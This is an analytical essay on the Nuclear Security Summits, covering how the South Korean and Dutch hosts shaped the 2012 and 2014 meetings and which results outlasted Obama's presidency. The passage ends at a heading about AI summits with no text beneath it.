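| Four-year goal | Leaders "welcome and join President Obama's call" | Leaders support "our joint call" | Kept, without Obama's name |
| Material in nuclear weapons | States are responsible for its security | The same | Kept |
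| Use of HEU | Conversion of reactors where "technically and economically feasible" | The same, with allowance for medical isotopes; states to announce steps by the end of 2013 | Date added, caveat kept |
| Separated plutonium | States will take "particular care" in securing and accounting for it | Covered only together with HEU | Weakened |
| National regulation | States will maintain effective rules and "maximize regulatory independence" | States encouraged to improve their legal and regulatory frameworks | Weakened |
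| CPPNM Amendment | Parties will speed up ratification; all states should act in line with it meanwhile | States urged to bring it into force by 2014 | Date added, interim appeal dropped |
| Radioactive sources | A general sentence in each document | Registers, recovery of lost sources, IAEA guidance | Expanded |
| Safety and security | No provision | A separate paragraph | Added |
| Cyber security of nuclear facilities | No provision | States encouraged to strengthen it | Added |
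| Smuggling | States commit to prosecuting it fully | States stress the need to be able to prosecute it, and share information through Interpol | Channel added, commitment weakened |

South Korea inherited most of the agenda. By Jun's count, eight of the ten subjects planned for the Seoul text came from the Washington documents. The most obvious South Korean addition is the paragraph on safety, which Seoul proposed and defended against objections from its main ally, the United States. Others sponsored the work on radioactive sources, and there is no sign that the cyber security provision was a South Korean idea.

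The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that the language had softened from "we will" in 2010 to "we encourage" in 2012, and the leaders do encourage something in 12 of the 13 numbered paragraphs. The criticism is fair for national regulation, where a promise to maintain effective rules became advice to improve them. It is less fair for reactors, because the 2010 commitment was already weak. In the White House text of the 2010 Work Plan, states only "will consider, where appropriate" converting them.

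South Korea was partly responsible for the softer wording. It chose to have a single document, so technical provisions from the Work Plan had to go into the leaders' own statement. The older promises still remained in effect, because the leaders agreed to keep using both Washington documents as a basis for their work.

### Did the wider agenda weaken the focus?

Critics worried mainly that leaders had limited time, and that discussing reactor accidents or radioactive sources in hospitals would leave less of it for uranium and plutonium. Dover warned before the summit that safety must not "water down" the work on vulnerable material. The table gives this view some support, since separated plutonium lost its own provision while less dangerous materials gained one.

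South Korean officials replied that nuclear security was still the main subject and that they were adding only what was relevant to it. Jun also argued that for most countries without weapons-usable material, radiological terrorism was the more pressing danger. If the summit had ignored it, they would have been spending their time on other countries' problems.

The record mostly supports the South Korean side. The two new subjects fill only two of the thirteen numbered paragraphs, and the same text includes the first target date for announcing steps on HEU. The disappointments over bomb material had other causes. Shortly before the summit, the Russian Foreign Ministry suggested that Moscow would make no new commitments to reduce its HEU. The participants also failed to conclude a deal to remove about 130 kilograms of nuclear material from South Africa. There is no evidence that dropping safety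 from the discussion would have changed either government's mind.

The additions may even have helped the original cause by bringing leaders to the meeting. Duyeon Kim writes that for months it was unclear whether every country would take part, and that including safety "helped considerably". In 2010 many leaders had come mainly to be seen with Obama. By 2012 some apparently also needed a subject that mattered at home, which South Korea had provided against Washington's initial wishes.

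## How the Netherlands shaped the 2014 summit

The Dutch could learn from two earlier summits. They kept most of the agenda but changed how the host prepared the meeting and how the leaders spent their time there.

### Why The Hague, and what the Dutch wanted

De Klerk, the Dutch sherpa, told Davenport and Horner in October 2013 that the summit mattered to his country because The Hague is home to the International Court of Justice and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and because the government counts peace, justice and international security among its core priorities. He said the Dutch also wanted to trace the source of nuclear material sometimes found in scrap metal passing through the port of Rotterdam, which is mostly harmless depleted or natural uranium. This helps explain their interest in nuclear forensics, the laboratory work of finding out where such material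 came from. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Nuclear Security Summit 2014* (2013) names the forensic investigation of nuclear incidents as a key Dutch objective.

The Netherlands has one power reactor, an enrichment plant, some research facilities and a business making medical isotopes. De Klerk acknowledged that a country with such a small nuclear industry can open it to outside reviewers more easily than others can. The Dutch had hosted several IAEA review missions in the previous six or seven years, accepting most of the recommendations and rejecting some that did not fit their system. They also published the reports without the appendix on individual sites, a practice that Choubey recommends to other countries. The Dutch were therefore already doing what they asked of other governments, which was to assure each other about security without revealing operational details.

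In May 2013 de Klerk set out his priorities at a Washington meeting, which the Carnegie Endowment summarised in *The Nuclear Security Summit in 2014* (2013). He wanted the CPPNM Amendment in force, better assurances, and closer work between governments and industry. He also hoped to pay more attention to radioactive sources and military material. Wilton Park, a British conference centre, held an expert meeting with the Dutch and British foreign ministries. The meeting produced a similar list, but it included limits on the use of HEU and plutonium and left out military material.

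Most of these aims were therefore widely shared by 2013. The one concerning industry was the most distinctively Dutch. In the White House's *Press Conference with President Obama and Prime Minister Rutte of the Netherlands*, Prime Minister Mark Rutte called it "very important to the Netherlands" and said that security measures should not harm the economy needlessly.

### Getting industry's advice in time

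De Klerk argued for working with industry because companies have to carry out the regulations governments write, and some of those regulations do not work in practice. He wanted every country to consult companies before adopting regulations, citing the United States, where anyone can comment on a proposed rule for a fixed period. He did not expect one model to suit every country, because some nuclear industries are state-owned and others are private.

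Nuclear companies had held their own summit in Seoul in 2012, but it had hardly any contact with the official preparations. Very soon after the Netherlands became the next host, the Dutch therefore asked Urenco, which runs their enrichment plant, to organise the next industry summit. The early start gave the industry's working groups time to report to the sherpas in Ottawa in October 2013. De Klerk expected a joint statement from the groups before mid-December, about a month before the sherpas met in Thailand to agree the communiqué. The industry summit took place in Amsterdam just before the leaders met, too late to change the communiqué, so any influence the companies had came from this earlier work.

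De Klerk could arrange the timing but could not make governments take the advice. Some did not want leaders to refer explicitly to a meeting of "captains of industry", and he said the chair could not force the issue. Choubey thinks each industry summit fitted with the official summit better than the one before, but she also describes a serious gap, because companies owned by or dependent on governments had blocked discussion of civilian plutonium. Companies that a host invites to advise may therefore have an interest in keeping a subject off the agenda.

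The leaders at The Hague made the summits' first call to limit stocks of separated plutonium. They asked states to keep them "to the minimum level", but only as "consistent with national requirements". In the Belfer Center's *Progress at The Hague Nuclear Security Summit*, Bunn puts civilian stocks at about 260 tonnes, more than in all the world's weapon stockpiles. Choubey says the qualifier was meant to make governments justify their policies, but a country that plans to use plutonium as reactor fuel could cite that plan as its requirement.

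Japan made a more concrete pledge, agreeing to give up about 500 kilograms of plutonium and HEU from a research facility at Tokai. In CSIS's *Outcomes from the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit* (2014), Sharon Squassoni calls this the largest single removal since the summits began. But Japan was to carry out the removal with the United States, and there is no sign that the Dutch had much to do with it.

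### Rutte's programme for the leaders

At his opening press conference, reproduced in Open Nieuwsbank's *Persconferentie Rutte voorafgaand aan de Nuclear Security Summit 2014* (2014), Rutte said that some countries would present their national statements as videos instead of speeches. He had also planned a discussion of how to respond to an act of nuclear terrorism and an informal session on the future of the summits for heads of delegation only.

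*The 2014 Nuclear Security Summit at The Hague* (Gill, 2020) credits Rutte with a "decisive impact on interactivity" among the leaders. Obama praised him just as highly at the closing session, though guests are expected to thank their hosts. In the same remarks, published by the White House as *President Obama Speaks at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2014), Obama said he had heard a consensus that the 2016 meeting should be a "transition summit", after which ministers and technical officials would take over most of the work. Officials could not easily have settled this among themselves, because it concerned how long their own leaders should stay involved.

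### The exercise

The terrorism session was set in a fictional country called Brinia, according to *World leaders play nuclear wargame at summit in The Hague*, a Reuters report in The National. In a briefing three days before the summit, the White House (2014) said the session would follow the opening plenary on the first afternoon.

The Jerusalem Post, citing the Telegraph, reports that actors in a series of videos played out a story in which terrorists had stolen material from a country with poor nuclear security and were about to attack a large Western city with a dirty bomb. The leaders had to decide, for instance, whether to warn the public and whether to work with other countries or act alone. They entered their answers on touch-screen tablets while a clock ran down, and discussed them afterwards. The NZ Herald reports that the answers were anonymous, which probably made it easier for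 a president to risk a wrong one.

The leaders also had to manage without their officials or written statements. A summit spokesman told the Telegraph that they had doubts at first but were more enthusiastic by the end. German Chancellor Angela Merkel reportedly grumbled about being asked to play a game, then told reporters that it had been "a new, helpful experience". *War games in The Hague* (McDonald-Gibson, 2014) quotes a Downing Street official who called the session innovative, but also mentions complaints from some leaders that it turned a serious issue into a game. Because the complaints came from unnamed people while those who praised the session could be quoted, the public record probably makes it look more popular than it was.

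Accounts of the weapon differ too. In the White House's *Press Gaggle by Senior Administration Officials en route Brussels, Belgium, 3/25/2014* (2014), an American official called it a radiological weapon, or dirty bomb. The Downing Street official was pleased that the terrorists "didn't succeed in making a bomb", and Bunn describes loose nuclear material for a bomb. These accounts may describe different stages of the scenario. The difference matters because a dirty bomb does not need HEU or plutonium and would be very unlikely to kill the hundreds of thousands of people mentioned in the Jerusalem Post. If that was the weapon, the exercise was a better argument for securing radioactive sources in hospitals than for removing uranium, the summits' main purpose.

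Squassoni points out that the leaders did not discuss the threat itself until the third summit, because it had not been on the agenda at the first two. Gill believes the exercise gave them an emotional connection with the issue and so helped whole governments to learn. Bunn, writing as the summit ended, also saw much wider acceptance that the threat was real. But Holgate later said that most of the participating countries did not believe in the threat. The Brinia exercise may have alarmed leaders without convincing them that terrorists would attack their own countries.

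### Communiqué first, gift basket second

As a rule, De Klerk tried every proposal in the communiqué first because he believed that the chair represents all the participants and is responsible for what they agree on together. He used gift baskets only for ideas that some governments clearly could not accept, since it was "better to have a gift basket than nothing at all".

The rule discouraged ambitious governments from taking every good idea into a smaller group and leaving the communiqué empty. It also gave a proposal's strongest opponents a large say in its wording. Officials at the preparatory meetings told Choubey that countries expected to support stronger measures were often silent in major debates because their experienced staff had moved on. The few governments that objected therefore seemed more representative than they were.

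Assurances went into the communiqué under this rule, but in a mild form. For the first time at a summit, the leaders endorsed a set of steps that states could take to show that their security was effective. Bunn notes that the steps appear under "Voluntary Measures", as things states "may consider". Choubey calls their inclusion a "tectonic shift in international norms", but she worked for NTI and helped lead the private meetings that had developed the idea, so she was judging her own project. Bunn is more convincing in his assessment that there were still no agreed global mechanisms for building confidence that states were really protecting their material.

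Gift baskets were easier to organise than they had been in Seoul, where some countries refused to join because the format was new and they had no time to study it. Argentina, India and Russia still objected on principle, saying that the summit should work by consensus. Their argument has some merit, since a large enough group can set standards that other countries come under pressure to meet without having negotiated them. But consensus also gave each of the three a veto. Choubey thinks they stressed it mainly to avoid commitments, and points out that most joint pledges were never relevant to every country. According to CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, many attendees suggested that gift baskets contained the most substantive commitments.

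### The 35-country statement

The most important gift basket of 2014 concerned the IAEA's advisory guidance on nuclear security. In the communiqué, the leaders only encouraged states to follow it. The United States, South Korea and the Netherlands wanted a firmer promise, so they drafted a joint statement, *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, which 35 of the 53 countries signed. The IAEA later issued it as information circular INFCIRC/869.

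The signatories promised to:

- meet or exceed the objectives of the IAEA guidance, through national regulations or other government measures;
- assess their own security, host regular peer reviews and act on the recommendations;
- ensure that the people responsible for nuclear security are demonstrably competent.

Rutte overstated the commitment when he told reporters that these countries had pledged to put the IAEA's recommendations into their national legislation. Bunn observes that they promised to implement only "the intent" of the recommendations, which they could do without legislation. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative* explains that the effect would depend largely on how each government interpreted its promise. Squassoni still thought the statement valuable because governments find it harder to back away from public commitments.

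The three sponsors had hosted all the summits so far. De Klerk first said that the Dutch had worked closely with the United States on the project, and mentioned South Korea and other countries later in the same interview. Each host had negotiated with every other government for one or two years and knew whom to ask for a signature. Sharing the sponsorship probably also made the statement look less like an American demand. Choubey recommended using former hosts in this way before 2016, because the American voice "may not be the most persuasive".

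By October 2013, five months before the summit, de Klerk was trying to "build a group of countries" for the pledge. He had evidently decided early that not all 53 countries would accept it.

The signatories included four nuclear-armed states: Britain, France, Israel and the United States. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign in The Hague. Neither did Saudi Arabia or Jordan (Schneider and Fletcher, *2014 Nuke Security Summit Paves Way for Future Regime*, 2014). Of the six African participants, only Algeria and Morocco signed (In On Africa, *Africa and the geopolitics of global nuclear security governance*, 2014). South Africa, which had refused to give up its HEU, was among the four that did not.

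Ken Luongo, president of the Partnership for Global Security, told a Washington audience that a country that fully carried out the pledge would have "the beginnings" of international standards. The list of signatures is not a reliable guide to which governments were more serious about nuclear security, although Luongo thought it was. China reported in The Hague that it was updating its regulations and "positively considering" an IAEA review, and Choubey suspects that its bureaucracy could not approve the statement in time. Russia reported that it already protected all its nuclear material at least to the level the IAEA recommends. If so, that part of the pledge would have required no change, and Russia more likely objected to the outside reviews or to group statements in general.

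Whatever Russia's reasons for not joining, its absence seriously limited the promise's reach because it held such large stocks of nuclear material. The sponsors had obtained a stronger promise by proceeding without countries that would not agree to it.

### Disarmament and military material

Other governments could use gift baskets for purposes the hosts did not share. A group of countries that favoured disarmament issued a joint statement in The Hague arguing that existing nuclear weapons were the greater danger. Gill calls the gift basket a "double-edged sword" for this reason. The disarmament group did not need Washington's consent to issue its statement, just as the sponsors of the 35-country statement did not need Russia's.

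The group had a point about the agenda, because the summits had paid little attention to military stocks. De Klerk told Davenport and Horner that he would like the leaders to declare that military material was at least as well protected as civilian material. He argued that about three-quarters of the nuclear material in nuclear-weapon states was outside weapons, in bulk storage, reactors and other forms, and that the ordinary principles of physical protection apply to it. But he accepted that any statement would depend mainly on how much the countries concerned were willing to say.

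Recent events supported his concern. In July 2012, three peace activists broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores HEU. In December 2013, press reports alleged that guards had slept on duty at Burghfield, a British site that assembles nuclear warheads. Shortly before the summit, former defence ministers and officials from Britain and France argued that governments could build confidence in the security of such sites without revealing secrets.

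Choubey interprets the communiqué's call for a "strengthened and comprehensive" nuclear security architecture (the whole set of treaties, organisations and guidance) as covering military material, but one adjective is weak support for that reading. The clearest progress was in the American national report, in which the United States described how it protects its military material and promised to report on it under Security Council Resolution 1540. At the closing press conference, Obama also included military material in the remaining work. De Klerk had raised the subject, but the nuclear-armed states decided how much to do about it.

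### A summit days after Crimea

Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March 2014, six days before the summit opened. Group of Seven leaders arranged to meet on the first evening, according to DutchNews' *Dutch prime minister opens nuclear summit, Obama visits Amsterdam* (2014). CNN's *Obama Speaks in The Hague, Addresses Russia Annexation of Crimea* (2014) reported that this meeting was not part of the original plan. Jan Techau of the Carnegie Endowment told journalists that Obama's visit had become much more about "a show of transatlantic unity" than about nuclear security. When Obama and Rutte took questions from the press at the end of the summit, the first was about President Putin's motives.

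The Ukraine crisis drew attention away from the summit but had less effect on its results. Officials had agreed the communiqué in January, and many of the pledges had been in preparation for months. Russia still took part in The Hague, though it stayed away in 2016. Obama used the crisis to argue for the summits, citing the removal of Ukraine's highly enriched uranium.

### How independent were the Dutch?

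De Klerk said that he and the Americans worked together "very intensively", and Gill writes that the Dutch pushed the earlier agreements further "in concert with the U.S." The South Koreans, by contrast, had put nuclear safety on the agenda despite American objections. There is no record of a similar dispute over a Dutch proposal. The two governments may have wanted the same things, so this doesn't prove that the Dutch followed American instructions.

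The exercise shows how hard it is to separate Dutch and American contributions. Rutte presented it as his own idea for making the conference interactive. Fox News (2015), relaying the Telegraph, reported that Obama had helped to plan it, and American officials said they had wanted to give the leaders a "scare you to death" shock. But the Dutch knew the method well, as their counterterrorism coordinator had organised a three-day exercise in Maastricht in February 2014. UNICRI's *Nuclear Security Summit Side Event @tomic 2014 Successfully Concluded* (2014) describes the same mixture of scenarios and multimedia there. The two governments probably designed the leaders' version together.

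The Dutch also departed from American preferences at home. In 2013 they decided to keep about six kilograms of HEU left over from converting two research reactors, because they considered their own storage site the safest and cheapest place for it. As a result, the host of the summit could not join a gift basket of countries that had given up all their HEU.

Obama announced in Berlin that there would be another summit in 2016, so the Dutch summit would no longer be the last. This could have changed the Dutch plans more than anything else, but De Klerk said it "hardly has had any effect on our preparations", and that he and the Americans had agreed on the motto "Full steam ahead to The Hague". As the host's negotiator, he would not have wanted other governments to think they could save their best pledges for Washington. He also admitted that bringing the CPPNM Amendment into force would now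 have to wait for 2016, although slow ratification caused that delay.

His remark is still believable for the work he controlled. The Dutch had given Urenco its task well before Berlin, and their main priorities were the same in October 2013 as in May. They had a good deal of freedom in preparing and running the meeting, and used it well, but they had much less say over its place in the series. De Klerk knew about the Berlin announcement in advance, but his account does not suggest that Obama had asked the Dutch whether there should be a fourth summit.

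## What continued without Obama, and what did not

Obama decided to hold a fourth summit, and no leader has called a fifth in the ten years since. The process may have depended on him in some ways but not others. Leaders might need a champion to start meeting, to keep meeting, or to preserve what they have achieved, and the evidence differs for each.

### Starting the series

The case that the summits depended on Obama is strongest for their beginning. Tobey argues that several conditions came together in 2009 that are unlikely to do so again: an urgent danger to every country, a list of useful steps that governments could already take, and a newly elected American president who cared about the subject and was exceptionally popular abroad. Only the president was new, since the danger and the list had both existed under Bush.

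At the Foreign Press Center in March 2016, Holgate reminded reporters that Russia had hosted what she called the very first nuclear security summit in Moscow in 1996, when President Boris Yeltsin received the Group of Seven. That meeting showed that a summit could happen without Obama, but it was much smaller and no series followed. It took a president who made nuclear security a personal priority to bring some fifty leaders together more than once.

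### The planned last summit

The 2016 Washington summit was planned as the last. Holgate told foreign journalists that the summits had been a "hallmark" of Obama's, so it was logical to end them with his administration. She also said that the leaders had decided in The Hague in 2014 to move the work into permanent institutions, and that nothing prevented a future leader from inviting the others again.

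The leaders adopted five action plans, one for each body or initiative that they expected to carry on the work. Tobey counts 137 specific commitments in them. In outline, the participating countries promised to:

- help other states carry out Resolution 1540, through the United Nations;
- support regular ministerial meetings at the IAEA and give the agency reliable funding;
- exchange more police information about nuclear smuggling, through Interpol;
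- run more exercises and training through the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT), a voluntary group that the United States and Russia chaired together;
- match countries that need help with countries that can give it, through the Global Partnership.

The summit countries made these promises as members of each body, so the plans could not bind the bodies themselves or the many members that had never attended a summit.

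Critics thought the plans added little. Bunn, quoted by Reif and Horner, found in them "few steps beyond what those institutions are already doing". Trevor Findlay, a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, called the IAEA plan "more wish list than action plan" because it gave the agency no new powers or money. Before the summit, an unnamed White House official had explained that the Americans were not asking for more because the CPPNM Amendment had taken over ten years to come into force and there was not enough support at the IAEA for binding standards.

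The summits could still persuade some governments at the end of the series. China and India did not join the joint statement on carrying out IAEA guidance at the 2014 summit in The Hague, but they had joined two years later. Jordan joined as well, which brought the total to 38 countries.

### The Contact Group

The Nuclear Security Contact Group was supposed to keep the sherpas in touch after the leaders stopped meeting. Its members would send senior officials to an annual meeting alongside the IAEA's General Conference to check progress on summit promises and decide what else to do. According to Sethi's account of Gill's book, the group would also let governments organise a future summit quickly if they needed one.

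Twenty-nine countries founded the group at the summit. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 24 October 2016 Received From the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016) lists 40 members by that October, including China, India and Israel but not Russia, Pakistan or South Africa, three countries that hold weapons-usable material. Canada was the first convener and invited any country that accepted the group's principles to join. Luxembourg, which had not taken part in the summits, wrote to the IAEA about the principles a few months later, according to the agency's *Communication dated 24 October 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2017).

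Tobey thought the group might become one of the summits' most important lasting achievements, but only if American diplomats gave it sustained, high-level attention under the next president. The first Trump administration took part. But Neakrase's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (2026) reports that the group struggled to keep senior officials involved and became dormant during the COVID-19 pandemic. Holgate's *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2025) describes it as "moribund" by June 2025.

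The pandemic only partly explains the network's decline, because other nuclear security meetings resumed afterwards. A more likely cause is that officials no longer had to prepare a leader for a summit, which had been their best argument with reluctant ministries. The network that Sherwood-Randall praised in 2014 was real, but its decline suggests that it depended heavily on the summits and could not replace them.

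### The IAEA's ministerial conferences

American officials placed more hope in the IAEA. In March 2016 Holgate told journalists that the agency's ministerial conferences on nuclear security could preserve some of the high-level attention and give countries a regular occasion to announce results.

Arms Control Today's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* describes these conferences as an extension of the summit process. It reports that at the first, in July 2013, representatives of 125 countries, including 34 ministers, adopted a declaration by consensus. The 2016 action plan supported a conference every three years, but after the one in December 2016, the agency held the next two in February 2020 and May 2024, and another is due in 2028.

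The December 2016 meeting produced only a weak declaration, which showed how difficult the transfer would be. According to a 2018 CSIS analysis based on interviews with diplomats and officials, countries that had not been at the summits refused to build on conclusions they had not negotiated. Countries that had attended became careful not to mention the summits when making proposals in Vienna. Some of the absent countries had wanted to attend, including Bulgaria, which was not invited in 2010. By choosing the guests, the White House had made the summits easier to run but had left the IAEA to deal with the resentment of excluded countries.

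Ministers adopted another declaration in 2020, and more of them attended than in 2016. In 2024, for the first time, they could not agree on one. There was still interest in the subject, and the IAEA's *Securing our Future* (2024) counts over 2,000 participants from 142 countries, but fewer ministers came. Arms Control Today's *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* reports that Iran objected to the draft. The conference's two presidents instead issued it as their own statement, which more than 70 countries supported.

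This failure had causes beyond the lack of a champion. Every IAEA member can take part in the agency's conferences and block a consensus, whereas the Obama administration had kept Iran out of the summits. Open membership alone does not explain the failure, because ministers had reached consensus under the same conditions three times before. Relations between the major powers had become much worse by 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

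Some governments returned to the summits' method for handling such disagreements. At the 2024 conference they issued two joint statements linking nuclear security to nuclear energy, each supported by at least 25 countries. Neakrase considers the gift-basket model underused and thinks it could help again if consensus fails in 2028. Even so, the conferences have not fulfilled Holgate's hopes from 2016. Ten years after the last summit, she wrote that efforts to continue the summits' "culture of deliverables" at the IAEA had "foundered".

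### Attention from later presidents

The presidents after Obama left the subject mostly to officials. In 2017 Christopher Ford, then a White House official and later an assistant secretary of state, said the work should become "regularized, routinized, and systematized". The aim was reasonable because a security system that depends on a president's attention every two years is fragile. But Sethi, reviewing Gill's book near the end of Trump's first term, wrote that this had not yet happened and that nuclear security did not appear to be a top priority for the administration.

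Under President Joe Biden, American diplomats sent the IAEA a joint proposal in March 2022 for further review conferences, at which parties to the amended CPPNM examine how the treaty is working. Two years later, the United States and Belgium led an international symposium on insider threats, the danger that a facility's staff might steal material or help a thief. These efforts kept the programme going but gave it little political weight.

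Trump's second administration made deeper cuts. Holgate writes that American budgets for international cooperation were already falling and then went into a "nosedive" as the administration reduced programmes and staff and considered abolishing whole organisations. She also criticises presidential orders for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules, including those on security, to make reactors easier to build. Her alarm is unsurprising, since she had spent her career building these programmes, but she had been just as frank about the summits' own failures.

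Obama's departure alone does not explain the fall in funding, because he had himself asked Congress for less in his last year. Holgate reports that most other donors were also reducing their contributions, and that one summit host, which she does not name, had said explicitly that its focus on nuclear security was over. She thinks progress does not inherently depend on American leadership, but that attempts to find other leaders and other money have had limited success. If she is right, the work may have depended on the United States at least as much as on Obama personally.

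### What became of the results

The results have lasted better than the meetings, though unevenly. The table combines the accounts of Neakrase and Holgate.

| Result of the summit years | Later record | What it needs to last |
|---|---|---|
| Countries cleared of weapons-usable material | Two more since 2016, against 15 during the summit years | Nothing, once the material has left |
| The amended CPPNM | In force; its parties agreed an outcome document by consensus in 2022 and plan to meet again in 2027 | National laws and a willingness to review them |
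| Joint pledges reissued as IAEA circulars | Most of the 11 inactive; three still produce regular work | A country that organises the work |
| IAEA reviews of physical protection | Three in 2024, against five or six a year before the pandemic | New invitations from governments |
| Public reporting on nuclear security | 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had reported in the two years before NTI's 2023 index | Repeated reports |

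The removals of nuclear material are the summits' most secure achievement. A leader's advocacy was probably important in getting Ukraine to give up its highly enriched uranium, but keeping the material out of the country does not require continued advocacy.

The treaty has also held up well. Its parties reached consensus in 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, when they could easily have failed. South Africa, which had refused Obama's request to give up its HEU and still has it, took the useful step of ratifying the Amendment in 2024, eight years after the last summit. But ratifications had become rare by the time Holgate wrote in 2025, with only five in the previous two years.

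Neakrase describes three of the joint pledges as active: the work on insider threats, led by Belgium and the United States; transport security, led by Britain; and reducing the use of HEU, led by Norway. Each has a government that treats it as its own job and calls the next meeting. Most of the other pledges have stalled. Joint pledges apparently need a champion if they are to last, but that champion can be an official in Oslo or Brussels rather than a president.

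According to Holgate, all new research reactors now use low-enriched uranium, a practice that seems to have taken hold without anyone enforcing it. No similar practice has taken hold for plutonium. France has significantly increased its plutonium production, and companies have proposed new reactors that would run on weapons-usable fuel.

Neakrase works for NTI, and Holgate used to work there and wrote her 2025 paper for it. Both rely on an index that NTI compiles. NTI campaigns for nuclear security, so it has a reason to emphasise neglect. But the general picture of decline is probably right, because the IAEA's own records confirm that the conference ended without a declaration, and both Neakrase and Holgate also report progress.

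### Why the record is hard to read

The leaders ended the series on purpose in the last year of Obama's presidency. Nobody had planned a fifth summit, so the absence of one under Trump is not good evidence that the meetings depended on Obama. No leader has revived the series in ten years, which suggests that none wanted to enough, but the leaders' agreement to hand the work to institutions also gave them a good excuse not to try.

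Relations between the United States and Russia collapsed over the same years. Russia stopped most nuclear security cooperation with Washington in late 2014, more than two years before Obama left office. A different president might have kept the summits going, but still without Russia, which had the largest stocks of nuclear material. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine then took up much of the time and money that governments might have spent on nuclear security.

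The HEU figures do not show whether governments still care. Past removals remain in place even if governments lose interest. The drop from 15 countries cleared to two could have happened even if they still cared, because by 2016 the countries that were easiest to persuade had already given up their material. Holgate describes the remaining holders of civilian HEU as unwilling or unable to act, for political or technical reasons, and some of them had already refused Obama.

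The guards, training and inspections that need money every year would be a much better test of what continued without Obama, but governments keep many of the details secret. The fall in IAEA reviews is a warning sign, but the reviews cover only the security that governments choose to show.

### Was the agenda exhausted?

Russia's Foreign Ministry gave its own explanation for the end of the summits, saying before the 2016 meeting that their political agenda "has been exhausted".

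This view is defensible. The four-year goal had expired, enough countries had ratified the CPPNM Amendment for it to take effect, and many of the removals that a leader could settle with one decision were complete. Tobey rejects the Russian conclusion as complacent but also writes that governments had taken many of the easy actions. Holgate observed in 2025 that many of the remaining risks need long-term management and cannot be permanently eliminated. Presidential summits may not suit ongoing work such as training guards.

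Russia's claim that the summit agenda was finished works better as a criticism of the format than as an explanation of Russia's absence. Much remained that only leaders could decide. South Africa still had its HEU, dozens of civilian research reactors still used the material, and the summits had barely addressed military stocks. Vladimir Putin also gave a different reason for staying away. According to Reif and Horner, he said on 7 April 2016 that the organisers had invited Russia to help draft only one of the five action plans, and that a big nuclear power could not attend without being able to influence the final documents. If Russia wanted more influence over the agenda, it cannot really have thought the agenda was finished.

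### Did Obama become a liability?

Tobey thinks that the president's appeal, which had drawn leaders to the 2010 summit, "became a liability in the end". The summits were so closely identified with Obama that Putin could snub him by refusing to come, and the two men reportedly got on badly. The CSIS analysis argues more generally that when leaders attended for the sake of good relations with Washington, bad relations became a reason to oppose the summits. Cuba and Iran, both long at odds with the United States, were among the loudest critics.

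The argument is partly convincing, but it gives too much weight to personality. After Russia annexed part of Ukraine and the United States responded with sanctions, Putin would have had reasons to boycott an American project under almost any president. Russian obstruction also continued after Obama left office. In March 2018 Holgate told Suzuki that Russian diplomats in Vienna were trying to weaken the IAEA's whole secretariat, its authority and its budget, with nuclear security as "collateral damage".

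Summit countries' reluctance to mention the summits at the IAEA is better evidence of lasting harm, but the CSIS analysis attributes this reluctance mainly to the guest list. A less famous host who invited only the same fifty countries would have caused much of the same resentment.

The analysis also suggests that a wider range of hosts would have made the process last longer. The three host countries were the United States and two of its allies. A Russian summit in 2012 might have given Moscow a stake in the series, but that stake is unlikely to have survived the annexation of Crimea two years later.

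### How often leaders can give a push

De Klerk predicted to Davenport and Horner in 2013 that summits would have less effect as they were repeated. This explanation does not depend on Obama or Russia, because repetition would limit any leader who championed the summits. On this view, a fifth and a sixth summit would each have achieved less than the one before, even with Obama in the chair, and the decline since 2016 was largely to be expected.

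He expected the benefits to last for some time once governments had examined their own security more closely. When those benefits faded, leaders would need to provide another "political injection", though he thought the interval would be much longer than two years.

De Klerk also suggested that IAEA reviews of countries' physical protection might take the place of summits. If every country came to accept such reviews as normal, he said, leaders might not need to meet, because the outside scrutiny would continue without them. By then, more than half of the participating countries had accepted a review, compared with fewer than five when the summits began. This was a sensible plan for keeping the results from depending on one leader's support, but it has not worked so far, since the agency carried out only three reviews in 2024.

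Holgate is more worried than de Klerk was. She told Suzuki that complacency was the biggest threat, because without leaders' meetings, governments that do not believe nuclear terrorism is a real danger would have little reason to behave well. Their views are compatible, since de Klerk expected the summits' effect to wear off and Holgate describes what happens as it does. Neither claims that one president could have kept up the pressure indefinitely.

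### Two processes that outlasted Bush

Obama's predecessor started two international processes that did not end with his presidency. They are useful comparisons, though neither is a close match.

Bush and Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT) in 2006 to help countries prevent and respond to nuclear terrorism. Officials ran exercises and shared methods of detecting smuggled material and tracing its origin. The initiative had hardly any formal structure, but it did not need a leader to call each meeting. The United States and Russia chaired it jointly, which gave Russia the influence that Putin said it lacked in the 2016 summit. Russia remained co-chair while it boycotted that summit and was still involved two years later, when the CSIS analysis recommended the initiative as an example of shared leadership.

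By June 2025 the GICNT had also stopped operating because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together, and a Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism had replaced it. Joint leadership had protected the initiative from a change of US president but made it depend on relations between the two governments. The GICNT is also only a partial test of whether a process can outlast its founders, because one of them, Putin, remained in power throughout.

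The Group of 20 is a clearer case of leaders continuing to meet without the person who first invited them. Finance ministers and central bank governors had been meeting as the Group of 20 since 1999. George W. Bush first brought the leaders together in Washington in November 2008, during the financial crisis, and they kept meeting after he left office two months later.

The Group of 20 shows that leaders' meetings can become regular without a champion, since Bush hardly championed them as Obama did the nuclear summits. It helped that the ministers' meetings already existed, that the chair passes from country to country, and that the agenda is broad enough for almost any leader to find something useful in it. The nuclear summits had a narrow subject and no rotating chair.

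Tobey proposed a way to combine the two. Leaders would discuss nuclear security every four years on the margins of a Group of 20 summit, with extra invitations for countries outside the group. The four-year gap would allow summit fatigue to pass, and no government would have to volunteer to host a separate meeting. But someone would still have to persuade that year's chair to fit nuclear security into an economic agenda, and convince the other leaders that it was worth their time.

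## How the AI summits differ: changing hosts and changing priorities

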